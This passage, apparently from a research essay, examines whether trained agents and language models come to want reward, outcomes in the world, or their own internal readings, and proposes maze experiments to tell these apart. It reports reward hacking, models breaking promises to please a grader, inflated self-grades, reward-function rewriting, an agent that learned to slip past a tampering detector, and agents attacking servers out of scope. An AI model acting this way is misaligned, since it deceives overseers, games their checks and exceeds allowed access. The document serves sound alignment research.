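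So training can push against representation-directed goals if it gives the agent chances to deceive itself and the grader checks the real outcome. Even then, it might only teach the agent to leave that particular switch alone. Without such chances, and under the conditions that made the two readings agree at the fork, a representation-directed agent makes the same choices as a world-directed one and gets the same rewards, so training doesn't favour either goal. Training also doesn't push against representation-directed goals if the reward depends on what the agent says about its success, as it does for models that grade their own work.

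### What reward does to a network

The alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes the idea that training will produce agents that want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that this doesn't make the agent want reward.

Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin. While the robot does this, its network computes things like where the nearest piece of trash is and how to grab it. Pressing the button strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button is what changes its network. Turner sees no reason why it would then try to seize the button, because its training never strengthened any computation aimed at the button. A robot that cares about putting trash away can also foresee that pressing the button itself would reinforce button-pressing,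 and that it would then collect less trash as a result.

One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects too. Evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that have this as their goal.

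Another reply relies on theorems showing that some learning algorithms converge to the policy that earns the most reward. Turner notes that if those theorems applied to people, and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, people would inevitably travel there to take it. The theorems assume exhaustive exploration, which real agents can't do because trying every available action even once would soon destroy them.

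These arguments are strong objections to the claim that reward-seeking is inevitable, but they don't fully answer Demski's question of what would remove a reward-seeking goal once it existed. If training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward, wanting the score and wanting a high credence both remain candidate goals.

The argument's scope is also in dispute. Turner later specified that it concerns policy-gradient methods without a built-in world model, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions. He accepts that the theoretical agent AIXI would maximise reward because its designer defined it that way. He suspects that whether an agent maximises reward depends on how much of its computation goes into searching through plans as it runs. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range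 of algorithms. One critic says the argument covers only a narrow, largely obsolete class of agents that includes neither people nor language models.

Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022, he reasoned that an agent early in its training wouldn't know about reward, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he says he hadn't appreciated that language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, because their training data discusses it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing its task.

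### Whether early values last

Turner and Demski also discussed whether designers could use the order of training to protect an agent's values. Turner suggested that the timing of reward may matter more than what the reward is for. Suppose an agent comes to value making diamonds before it understands its own training. By the time it does, its diamond-seeking computations already produce the rewarded actions, so training does little to strengthen new computations that aim at reward.

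Under a simple policy-gradient method, cheese-seeking computations that develop first could slow the growth of reward-seeking ones. When the maze agent turns right and gets a reward, the method raises the score that sets the probability of "right", in proportion to one minus that probability. If the cheese-seeking computations have already raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, an equally large reward raises the score only one-fiftieth as much. A reward-seeking computation that appears at this stage would grow very slowly, although it would grow faster in new situations where the agent was less sure what to do.

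Demski disagreed, but said he had low confidence. He drew on the theory that the weights of a large network move so little during training that their effects on its output are close to linear. If so, each piece of training data pushes the network in roughly the same direction whether it comes early or late. It is as if all the possible goals were present from the start, so teaching the agent about diamonds first wouldn't give diamonds much of an advantage. He thought this might be truer of language models than of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

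Turner replied with the example of an agent that values diamonds, finds out about its training, and sets its own learning rate to zero before the next update. Later rewards cannot change this agent's values, so the order of events matters for it. But few designers would want to rely on an agent that can switch off its own training. Demski accepted that it might be possible to lock in some values early, before an agent is sophisticated enough to model its training, but he had trouble imagining powerful methods for doing so.

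Demski and Turner also disagreed about whether an agent's motivations can predict reward at all. Demski's argument compares goals by how well they predict the rewards. Turner thinks this misdescribes reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever made the rewarded action more likely, whether or not it predicted anything. Turner's objection seems right about a network that only outputs actions, but some agents contain a part that predicts reward, and they use it to choose actions.

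### When a wrong estimate prevents wireheading

Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes agents with a world model and a value function, a learned estimate of future reward that the agent uses to compare plans. After each experience, if the reward differs from what the agent expected, a simple rule changes the value attached to whatever the agent was thinking about. Byrnes compares the rule to a little demon that edits the agent's desires without understanding them.

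This agent plans by consulting the value function, but it may end up wanting candy, because the rule has attached value to the concept of candy. Byrnes considers a person who likes candy and later learns that certain signals in their brain predict the same reward. If the concept of candy already predicts the reward, the reward is no longer surprising, so the rule attaches no value to the brain signals. He calls this "finders keepers". This is one reason to expect that an agent that learned to want cheese wouldn't come to want its own internal reading just by learning that the reading exists.

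Timing may also make the agent less likely to value reward itself. If credit goes mainly to whatever comes shortly before a surprise, the reward signal arrives too late to get much. But the same rule may tend to favour simple features of the agent's input over abstract concepts, so an agent meant to value cheese might value yellow pixels instead. Byrnes expects that if a desire for reward does form, it will probably be weak and compete with other desires, as it does in most people.

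He has also argued that agents like this can avoid wireheading because their value functions are wrong about it. He believes, for example, that if he had an electrode in the right part of his brain, stimulating it all day would feel extremely important. But his value function hasn't learned this because he has never experienced it, so he doesn't crave an electrode. If he tried one for a while, his value function would learn this and he would become addicted.

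Suppose the maze contains a button that gives the agent the maximum reward of 1, and the agent has never pressed it. Its world model correctly predicts this reward, but its value function assigns 0.05 to pressing the button and 0.9 to going right, so it goes right. If a designer improved the value function to use everything in the world model, its estimate for the button would rise to 1 and the agent would press it. Byrnes thinks an agent that chose plans using a perfect estimate of future reward would almost certainly try to wirehead. He expects that programmers may sometimes deliberately keep the estimate inaccurate.

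Experience can also remove the protection. If the update rule moves the estimate halfway towards the reward after each press, four accidental presses would raise it from 0.05 to about 0.94, and the agent would then prefer the button to the cheese.

A critic of this account thinks it requires designers to get the agent's intelligence exactly right. Suppose an agent gets its reward when someone presses a button. A very simple agent would be happy with a video of the press, and a smarter one would want the actual button pressed. A slightly smarter one would realise that a wire runs from the button to its reward circuit, and would want to get at the wire. On Byrnes's account, though, the agent soon learns to ignore the video because no reward follows it. Finding out about the wire doesn't make the agent want to short-circuit it, just as learning how a drug works doesn't make someone an addict.

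This addresses the worry about intelligence better than the worry about accuracy. The agent is safe only while its value function lags behind its world model, and a designer who wants it to plan well in unfamiliar situations has a reason to close that gap. Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem, because most reinforcement-learning research uses environments in which agents can't reach their own reward signal. A commenter on Byrnes's argument points out that researchers could therefore keep improving algorithms that would wirehead if used outside those environments.

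It also matters what the estimate is an estimate of. In a set of slides, de Font Reaulx compares reward signals to the retinal signals that the brain uses to update its estimate of how far away something is. That estimate is about distance, not about the retina. Similarly, he argues, reward is evidence about value, and a manufactured reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. If an agent's value function worked this way, making it more accurate would make the agent more resistant to wireheading. But such a value function is difficult to get by training, because the rewards fit an estimate of reward at least as well as they fit an estimate of what the reward is evidence for.

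### What trained models have done

Researchers have recently tested many language models for reward hacking, which usually means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Most of the results concern the task and the score, and provide little evidence about whether a model cares about its own internal representations.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether values a model learns early survive later training that rewards the opposite. They trained the language model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations, using documents about the constitution, then example answers that followed it, and then reinforcement learning with another model as the judge. Next, they trained the model in coding environments where cheating earned reward. They evaluated it on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions,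 so that a model can pass only by cheating.

On one set of these tasks, a model trained without the constitution went from cheating on 3% of them to cheating on 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it didn't reduce the cheating. But they cheated less than the original model on a different kind of task, in which the prompt describes a flawed way of grading a short piece of writing. Some effects of the earlier training therefore lasted, mostly on tasks unlike those in the later training.

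This is only partial evidence against Turner's suggestion about early values. His diamond-seeking agent kept getting reward for making diamonds, while these models got reward for breaking their rule. Gpt-oss-20b had presumably also been trained on text about reward before this training began. Khursheed and colleagues review other studies with mixed results. In one, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later capabilities training, while in another a small amount of conflicting data erased what a model had learned about its values.

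The results bear on whether a model does the task or pursues the score, and even on that question they are ambiguous. A model that special-cases a test might want a high score, or it might have learned a habit that used to earn one. In his later essay, Turner distinguishes between finding an unintended way to complete a task and trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks nearly everything people call reward hacking is the first kind. A commenter on the essay suggests that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, but probably wouldn't overwrite the reward if they could.

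The distinction isn't always clear. Another commenter mentioned a model that was supposed to speed up a function and instead made the timer return zero. Someone replied that it helps to trace the causal chain from the task to the reward signal and ask which point the model is aiming at. On this view, the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so tampering with it doesn't show that the model was aiming at the reward itself. An agent's credence about its own success isn't necessarily on that chain.

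Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training which rewards forbidden behaviour may have contributed to recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew. They cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of the company Hugging Face even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. This behaviour alone doesn't show which of the three targets the agents were pursuing.

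In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) edited models' beliefs to test whether models act on what they think a grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. In the main example, one set said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

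They did this with an early and a late version of o3, both from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

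The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also averaged results over 14 coding evaluations, using style preferences such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, a version that had learned to hack rewards shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

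This is better evidence than cheating alone that a model cares about the score, because changing the model's beliefs about the grader changes what it does. But it doesn't show why the model cares about the grader. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Models can also distort the measurement if they recognise that it's a test.

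The experiment also can't distinguish world-directed goals from representation-directed ones, for the same reason the edited maze couldn't. A model whose goal is the grader's approval and one whose goal is to be confident of having it would both act on the edited belief.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited small grid environments designed for studying AI safety. It found that language-model agents hacked their rewards there and that reinforcement learning didn't correct the failures. It attributed this to training capable models on a stand-in for the intended goal. These results also concern the gap between the task and the score.

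Self-grading comes closer to the agent's own assessment of its success. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* compared three ways of rewarding two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the first, the reward was an external measure of accuracy. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, or summarising news articles in one sentence.

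The paper proves that a model earns more by giving itself a grade of 1 than by working honestly whenever honest work can't earn full marks. If the best honest summary would earn 0.2, for example, a false grade of 1 gains at least 0.8 each time. When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, they rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, its accuracy was about 0.20. The models' grades for summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55 when the grades didn't set the reward and by about 0.92 when they did, so the models were already overconfident, and controlling the reward made them considerably more so. The gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75.

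These numbers are evidence about the score, because a grade is what the model writes down, not its credence that the answer is good. A model could write "1" while representing the answer as poor, and the study didn't examine the models' internal representations to check. Turner's account also explains the inflation without assuming the model has a goal. The training method made high grades more common because they earned more reward, much as stimulation may have made the rats' bar-pressing more common.

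In an older experiment, reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. When the models then had the chance to rewrite their own reward function, in an environment they hadn't trained on, they sometimes did. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in less than 1% of trials, and that it still happened after the models were retrained not to game the earlier environments, and after they were trained to be harmless. The review considers the result concerning but points out that the artificial training might not resemble anything that happens naturally. Turner takes the low rate as support for his view, since the models almost never tampered with the reward function when they could have.

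Even the rare cases of tampering concerned the score, not the models' internal representations. The reward function was code outside the network, and rewriting it changed what the grader would record.

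## Behavioural experiments that separate the two readings

Tampering with a reward function can't show whether an agent values its own representations. A test of that needs a case where the agent foresees that its representations won't match the world, because otherwise a goal about the world and a goal about the representations usually lead to the same choices. Several such cases can arise in the maze, and in each one the two goals rank the agent's options differently.

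### A switch that sets the reading

The experimenter puts a switch at the fork. Flipping it permanently sets the agent's variable "I am at the cheese" to "true" and ends the walk, without moving anything in the maze. The agent still assigns a probability of 0.9 to the cheese being on the right, and expects to see clearly when it arrives.

The agents make the same choices as with the earlier switch. The world-directed agent goes right because it scores going right at 0.9 and flipping the switch at 0. The representation-directed agent flips the switch because it scores that at 1 and going right at 0.9.

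If the variable went back to tracking the evidence a moment after the agent flipped the switch, flipping it would not help an agent that cares about the variable's reading at the end of the episode. If the agent could flip the switch and then keep walking, an agent that cared a little about both the variable and the world might do both.

An agent may have mixed goals, and the basic version of the test is bad at detecting them. Suppose an agent gives weight w to its reading and 1 − w to being at the cheese. Going right scores 0.9 whatever w is, because the agent expects 0.9 for both the reading and the cheese. Flipping the switch scores w, so the agent flips it only if w is above 0.9. An agent that cared mostly about its reading, with w = 0.8, would go right, as would an agent that cared only about cheese.

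The experimenter can fix this by making the cheese harder to get. If the best route has only a 0.1 chance of reaching cheese, the agent flips the switch when w is above 0.1, while a purely world-directed agent keeps walking. The experimenter could roughly estimate w by varying this chance and finding the point where the agent starts flipping the switch.

Even if the agent consistently refuses, that rules out only that it values its later reading. It might still value a fixed table of observations and actions.

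### Erasing the record

Some agents may avoid the switch because it looks like tampering, so the next test requires no tampering by the agent. The agent's task is now to get cheese into a store, and the experimenter offers two ways to do it. Option A succeeds with probability 0.9, but the experimenter then resets the agent's credence that the store contains cheese to 0.5. Option B succeeds with probability 0.6, and the agent remembers the result.

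The world-directed agent picks A because A gives a 0.9 chance of cheese and B gives only 0.6. The representation-directed agent expects a credence of 0.5 after A. After B, it expects a credence of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6, so it picks B. It accepts a much lower chance of real cheese for a slightly higher expected credence.

This prediction fails if the agent can later work out what it chose. Suppose the reset removes its memory of the choice but not of the offer. If it later gives probability q to having picked A, its credence that the store has cheese should be

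0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.3q.

This is at least 0.6, and higher if the agent thinks it might have picked A. The representation-directed agent then has a reason to pick A as well, and the test no longer separates the two goals. So the experimenter has to erase the offer along with the choice, and remove clues such as the time on a clock or the agent's position in the maze.

It also helps to vary r, the credence that the agent returns to. The representation-directed agent should pick B when r is below 0.6 and A when r is above 0.6, while the world-directed agent should always pick A. A habit would be unlikely to produce a switch at exactly 0.6.

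A world-directed agent might also want to keep the record if it will need the record later to decide whether to fetch more cheese. The choice should therefore be the last one the agent makes. As a further control, the experimenter can attach a similar reset of an unrelated credence to option A. If the agent avoids that reset too, it probably dislikes resets in general.

### A costly check

People sometimes avoid a medical test because they would rather not know the result. An agent that values its own internal reading might likewise avoid checking it. An experiment to detect this needs careful design, because an honest check on a credence can raise it as well as lower it. Finding nothing wrong raises the credence a little.

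A record that reads "true" is at its maximum value. Suppose the agent marks the cheese as "stored" once it is 85% sure, and it is now 90% sure. It can look inside the store by giving up 0.02 of reward. If the store is empty, it can try to fetch a replacement. The attempt succeeds half the time, and the agent sees the result.

An agent that wants cheese in the store scores 0.9 if it doesn't look and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.93 if it does, so it looks. An agent that wants the mark to read "true" also scores 0.93 if it looks, but it scores 1 if it doesn't, so it leaves the store closed. Even if looking carried no penalty, this agent would give up as much as 0.05 to avoid it.

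An agent that values its credence rather than the mark would also give something up to look, because it gives each option the same score as the world-directed agent does. To tell these two agents apart, the experimenter can announce in advance that the credence will stay fixed at 1 unless the agent looks, and have the agent commit to a plan before the change. Not looking then scores 1 for the credence-valuing agent too.

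The design needs the possible replacement because an agent that wants cheese has no reason to give anything up for information it can't use. Without the replacement, neither agent would look. An agent that still gives something up to look probably just likes looking, so its willingness to inspect the store isn't evidence that it cares about the cheese.

### Changing the camera or the interpretation

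Xu and Hubinger discuss agents that take their goal from the state of the environment, from an observation or from their own internal state. An agent that watches a person and adopts whatever goal the person seems to have could be any of the three. They suggest distinguishing these agents by changing how the environment produces observations, or how observations produce internal states. The same method can be adapted to test what an agent values.

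Suppose the agent is certain that the cheese is at the left dead end and a bare grey wall is at the right. It also knows that a change will take effect when it reaches either one. The experimenter can either fit a lens that swaps yellow and grey, so that the wall looks like cheese and the cheese looks like wall, or alter the step inside the agent that turns pictures into the variable "I am at the cheese". Because the agent knows about the change in advance, it should go to whichever dead end will give it what it values.

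| Change on arrival | Wants to be at the cheese | Wants the camera to show yellow | Wants the variable to read "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens swaps the colours, interpretation stays the same | Left | Right | Right |
| Lens swaps the colours, interpretation adjusts to match | Left | Right | Left |
| Lens stays the same, interpretation swaps | Left | Left | Right |

An agent that wants cheese goes left every time, but so does an agent that hasn't understood the changes. The result is therefore much more informative if the agent sometimes goes right.

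*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a related case, in which two predictive models could store the same belief differently. One might store 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 and not state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), while the other stores it as (0.1, 0.9). If an agent's reward depends directly on these numbers, replacing one model with the other can reverse what the reward encourages, even though the world has not changed. An agent that expects its later self to act on the new model may therefore try to keep the old one, but an agent that plans as if it will always use its present model has no such incentive.

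The experimenter could therefore also offer to reverse the numbers and adjust the rest of the network so that the agent behaves exactly as before. An agent that wants one particular number to be high has a reason to give something up to prevent this, but an agent that wants cheese does not, and neither does one that wants to be confident of having cheese, however the network stores that confidence.

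### Other reasons to leave the switch alone

An agent that doesn't know what the switch does will score it at 0 with either goal. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) reports this problem in gridworlds, which are simple mazes made of square tiles. The agents' objective was reward, and one blue tile would give them the maximum reward from then on. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, but agents with less computing power didn't always identify the opportunity. Someone who watched only a weak planner might have concluded that it didn't want to tamper with its reward.

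To check whether the agent understands the switch, the experimenter can build a maze where flipping it helps the agent get cheese. The cheese is behind a door, and a scanner opens the door if the agent's variable reads "true". Flipping the switch doesn't end the walk in this maze, so an agent with either goal should flip it if it knows what the switch does. Before the test, the agent should see the switch and the scanner work separately but never together, so that it can't have just learned that the switch opens the door. If the agent flips the switch here but not at the fork, ignorance is a poor explanation of the refusal.

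The agent may also have seen nothing like the switch in training, so its response could be close to arbitrary. Practising with the real switch would spoil the test, because rewarding only real cheese would teach the agent not to flip the switch. The agent can instead practise on switches that change variables unrelated to cheese, such as its record of the colour of the walls. The reward should be the same whether or not it uses them.

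An agent trained to leave equipment alone may refuse the switch because of that training. To control for this, the experiment can include a second switch that looks the same but brings the cheese closer. An agent that also refuses the second switch would probably have refused the first whatever its goal was.

Agents can also flip switches for reasons that have nothing to do with their readings. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) offers no principled way to distinguish an agent that tampers with its feedback from one that just fails to keep the equipment working, and recommends comparing each agent with a baseline. In the maze, this could be an identical but unconnected switch. An agent that flips the dummy as often as the real switch isn't flipping the real one to affect its variable.

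The remaining possibility is habit. An agent that has walked down corridors millions of times may walk down this one simply because it is used to doing so. Philosophers have faced a similar problem with people.

### The experience machine and its reversal

In 1974, Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He assumed that most people would refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers have taken this as a strong reason to think that pleasure isn't the only thing that is good for us. Everitt and Hutter note the parallel with artificial agents and think that a reward maximiser would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the environment would not.

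Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. But they may have preferred it only because they didn't want to give up the lives they already had. To test this, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the scenario. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to unplug.

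If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, one might expect most of them to want to leave it if they were already inside. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) reports that 87% of De Brigard's participants preferred to stay when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was that of a millionaire in Monaco. In a neutral version that emphasised the status quo, 59% preferred to stay. Smith ran a similar test on a more varied group in two countries, and 71% preferred to stay.

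De Brigard concludes that it is wrong to treat people's refusal of Nozick's machine as evidence that they value contact with reality, because their attachment to the status quo also explains it. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as a possible influence.

The figures show that the status quo matters, but leave open whether reality matters too. Only 24 people answered the prison version, and De Brigard didn't test Nozick's original scenario, so the comparison with the 66 out of 79 is between different samples. Smith also objected that the two scenarios differ in what people would lose, including their relationships. In the reversed scenario, the status quo still attracts people, but it now favours the machine.

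Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking what would be best for a stranger called Boris. In one experiment, 45 of 93 students (48%) recommended the experience machine when it would replace the life Boris was used to, and 75 of 124 (60%) recommended it when neither option was the status quo. The difference of 12 percentage points is only borderline significant. In a later version without a status quo, about 55% recommended the machine.

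But in those scenarios, life in the machine was much more enjoyable than real life, so someone could value reality and still recommend the machine. Rowland made the two lives equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 then said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Together, the results are consistent with people caring about both reality and enjoyment, and tending to stick with what they have.

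The maze agent can also face a reversed test. It starts at the fork with the variable already stuck at "true", and it can see that the switch is on. It can either turn the switch off and walk right, or leave everything as it is. The world-directed agent scores these options at 0.9 and 0, so it turns the switch off. The representation-directed agent scores them at 0.9 and 1, so it leaves the switch on.

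| What drives the agent's choice | Switch starts off | Switch starts on |
|---|---|---|
| Being at the cheese | Leaves it off | Turns it off |
| The variable reading "true" | Turns it on | Leaves it on |
| Keeping things as they are | Leaves it off | Leaves it on |
| Using any switch it finds | Turns it on | Turns it off |

The original test alone can't distinguish an agent that wants cheese from one that never touches anything. Running both tests can, because each kind of agent produces a different pair of results.

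### How much a refusal should count

Suppose an experimenter starts by assigning probability 0.5 to the agent being world-directed and 0.5 to it being representation-directed. These probabilities are illustrative. Bayes' rule multiplies each one by how likely the observed behaviour is if the agent has that kind of goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The agent first follows a belief edit. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, and the agent would follow the edit with probability 0.95 under either one, the probability that its goal is world-directed is still 0.475/(0.475 + 0.475) = 0.5.

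Next, the agent declines the switch. A world-directed agent might do this with probability 0.9. A representation-directed agent might do it with probability 0.3, because it may not know what the switch does. The probability that the agent is world-directed therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

Now suppose the agent has already passed the scanner test, which agents with either goal are equally likely to pass. A representation-directed agent that understands the switch would rarely decline it, say with probability 0.05. If the agent declines the switch, the probability that it is world-directed is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 0.95. If it flips the switch instead, that probability drops to about 0.10.

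Repeating the switch test many times is a poor substitute for checking that the agent understands the switch. A representation-directed agent would have the 0.3 probability of declining if there were about a 26% chance that it didn't understand the switch and so always declined, and it otherwise declined 5% of the time. An agent that doesn't understand the switch in one maze probably won't understand it in the next, so a second refusal leaves the probability that the agent's goal refers to the world at about 0.75. Treating the two refusals as independent would wrongly raise it to 0.9.

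The calculation also assumes that there are only two possibilities. Suppose we assign a probability of 0.4 to each goal and 0.2 to a rule against touching switches, which would make the agent refuse every time. Even if the agent understands the switch, a refusal leaves only a 0.62 probability that it is world-directed, and a 0.34 probability that it is following the rule. We can then test whether it uses the switch that brings the cheese closer. Agents with either goal might do so with probability 0.9, and a rule-follower with probability 0.05. If the agent uses that switch, the probability that it is world-directed rises to 0.92, which a long series of refusals could not achieve because a rule-follower would refuse too.

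### Agents that could tamper with their feedback

The closest experiments on trained agents used REALab, a simulated 3D environment that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind. In most simulations, an agent can't affect the channel that delivers its reward. In REALab, the reward is stored in the environment as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away. Moving one block corrupts the reward for a single step, while moving the other corrupts it permanently.

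In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on a task with apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read from the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the number it should have read.

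| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reads its reward from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Receives its true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval for the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent mostly ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The agent that received its true reward directly had nothing to gain from moving them, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often agents disturb the blocks by accident.

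The penalty didn't work, even though its detector had caught every tampering episode when Uesato and colleagues tried it on another standard agent. The agent trained with the penalty learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector. An experimenter relying on the detector would have mistaken many of these episodes for honest ones.

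The two approval agents learned from scores for individual actions, given by a network already trained on the task instead of a human supervisor. They tried to maximise only the next score. The agent that got approval for the action it had just taken collected apples until its route brought it close to a block, then tampered, but it didn't go out of its way to reach the blocks. A switch test could miss an agent like this if the switch were several steps from its usual route, so the switch should be within reach.

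Decoupled approval separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor scores. The agent picks both independently using the same policy, and learns only from the score. Suppose that collecting an apple deserves a score of 1 and moving a block deserves 0, but moving a block adds 100 to any score the agent receives. In ordinary training, moving a block gets 100 and collecting an apple gets 1. With decoupling, if the agent actually moves a block half the time, both scores rise by 50 on average. Collecting an apple then gets 51 and moving a block gets 50, so the agent still learns to prefer apples. Uesato and colleagues prove that this works when tampering adds the same amount to every score, but note that many realistic kinds of tampering don't meet this condition.

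The standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and the decoupled agent in 6%, although both had the same opportunity. This is good evidence about which behaviour each training method reinforces, but weak evidence about what the agents wanted, because the blocks were available throughout training. The standard agent may just have been repeating a habit that had earned high readings. The decoupled agent's low rate of tampering doesn't show how it would respond to a new opportunity to tamper that it understood.

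The blocks are also outside the agent, like a grader's score, so wanting them to be far apart would be a world-directed goal.

Everitt and colleagues describe a gridworld in which the agent can alter what it sees. The agent gets reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area, but it sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward depends on what it sees. Each time it visits a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view. The most rewarding plan is to visit that tile four times, filling its view with fakes, and then go to the goal area. If the reward depended instead on the agent's beliefs about the diamonds, the fakes would be useless as long as those beliefs stayed accurate. This analysis was theoretical, and they left experiments for later. Like the picture of cheese, the fake diamonds wouldn't distinguish an agent that values its beliefs from one that values real diamonds.

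Majha and colleagues tested four versions of their blue tile. It could replace the reward signal, the rule that calculates reward, the agent's observations, or the process that produces those observations. The agents sought out all four versions. Majha and colleagues also discuss an agent that overwrites its own beliefs, or the code that updates them, to get more reward, but they didn't build a tile for either case.

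None of these experiments isolates the agent's own representation, because none lets a trained agent change what it will later believe about its success while its feedback, its observations and the outcome stay the same. Majha and colleagues' gridworld already displays the agent's probability of finding reward on each tile, so a tile that overwrote those probabilities might not be hard to add. But their agents pursue reward because a programmer wrote that objective into them. To find out what training produces, researchers would have to test such a tile on an agent that had learned its goal.

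## Evidence from inside the network

A tile that overwrites an agent's beliefs would create a mismatch between those beliefs and the world, which the agent could foresee. Researchers can also create such a mismatch by editing the network directly. They have already edited several trained agents, changing an agent's representation of where things are, its representation of what it is about to do and, with less success, its goal. All the results so far are consistent both with goals that refer to the world and with goals that refer to internal representations, but similar edits could distinguish the two.

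### Editing where things are

In the best-known early example, Mini and colleagues (2023) found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations) about halfway through the maze network tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time if it was in the same place. Moving the real cheese to a square drew the network there more reliably than editing these channels did, so other activations probably track the cheese too.

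These edits changed a world variable, the location of the cheese. A network with either kind of goal would head for the new location, as with the hypothetical edit at the fork.

Arghal and colleagues tried a similar edit on GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that steers through grids written as text. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that no move was right in both. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, while copying them at every layer always did, provided the activations were those at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs where it should have.

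This was also an edit to a world variable. Arghal and colleagues think the model spreads the information across layers, which would explain why changing one layer does nothing. But changing every layer at the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. Doing so confirms that the model's moves depend on the grid, which would be true with either kind of goal.

Researchers can also correct an agent's beliefs by adding text to its history. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) did this in cases where agents had neglected an observation, adding a correct description of the environment. Probes indicated that the agents then adopted the correct belief, and the agents succeeded at their tasks more often. Accurate beliefs help an agent that wants to succeed, but they also help one that wants to end up believing it has succeeded, if it expects to update its beliefs honestly.

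### Editing a plan

Bush and colleagues edited a plan inside an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. For each square, they used probes to read two predictions from the agent's activations: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never".

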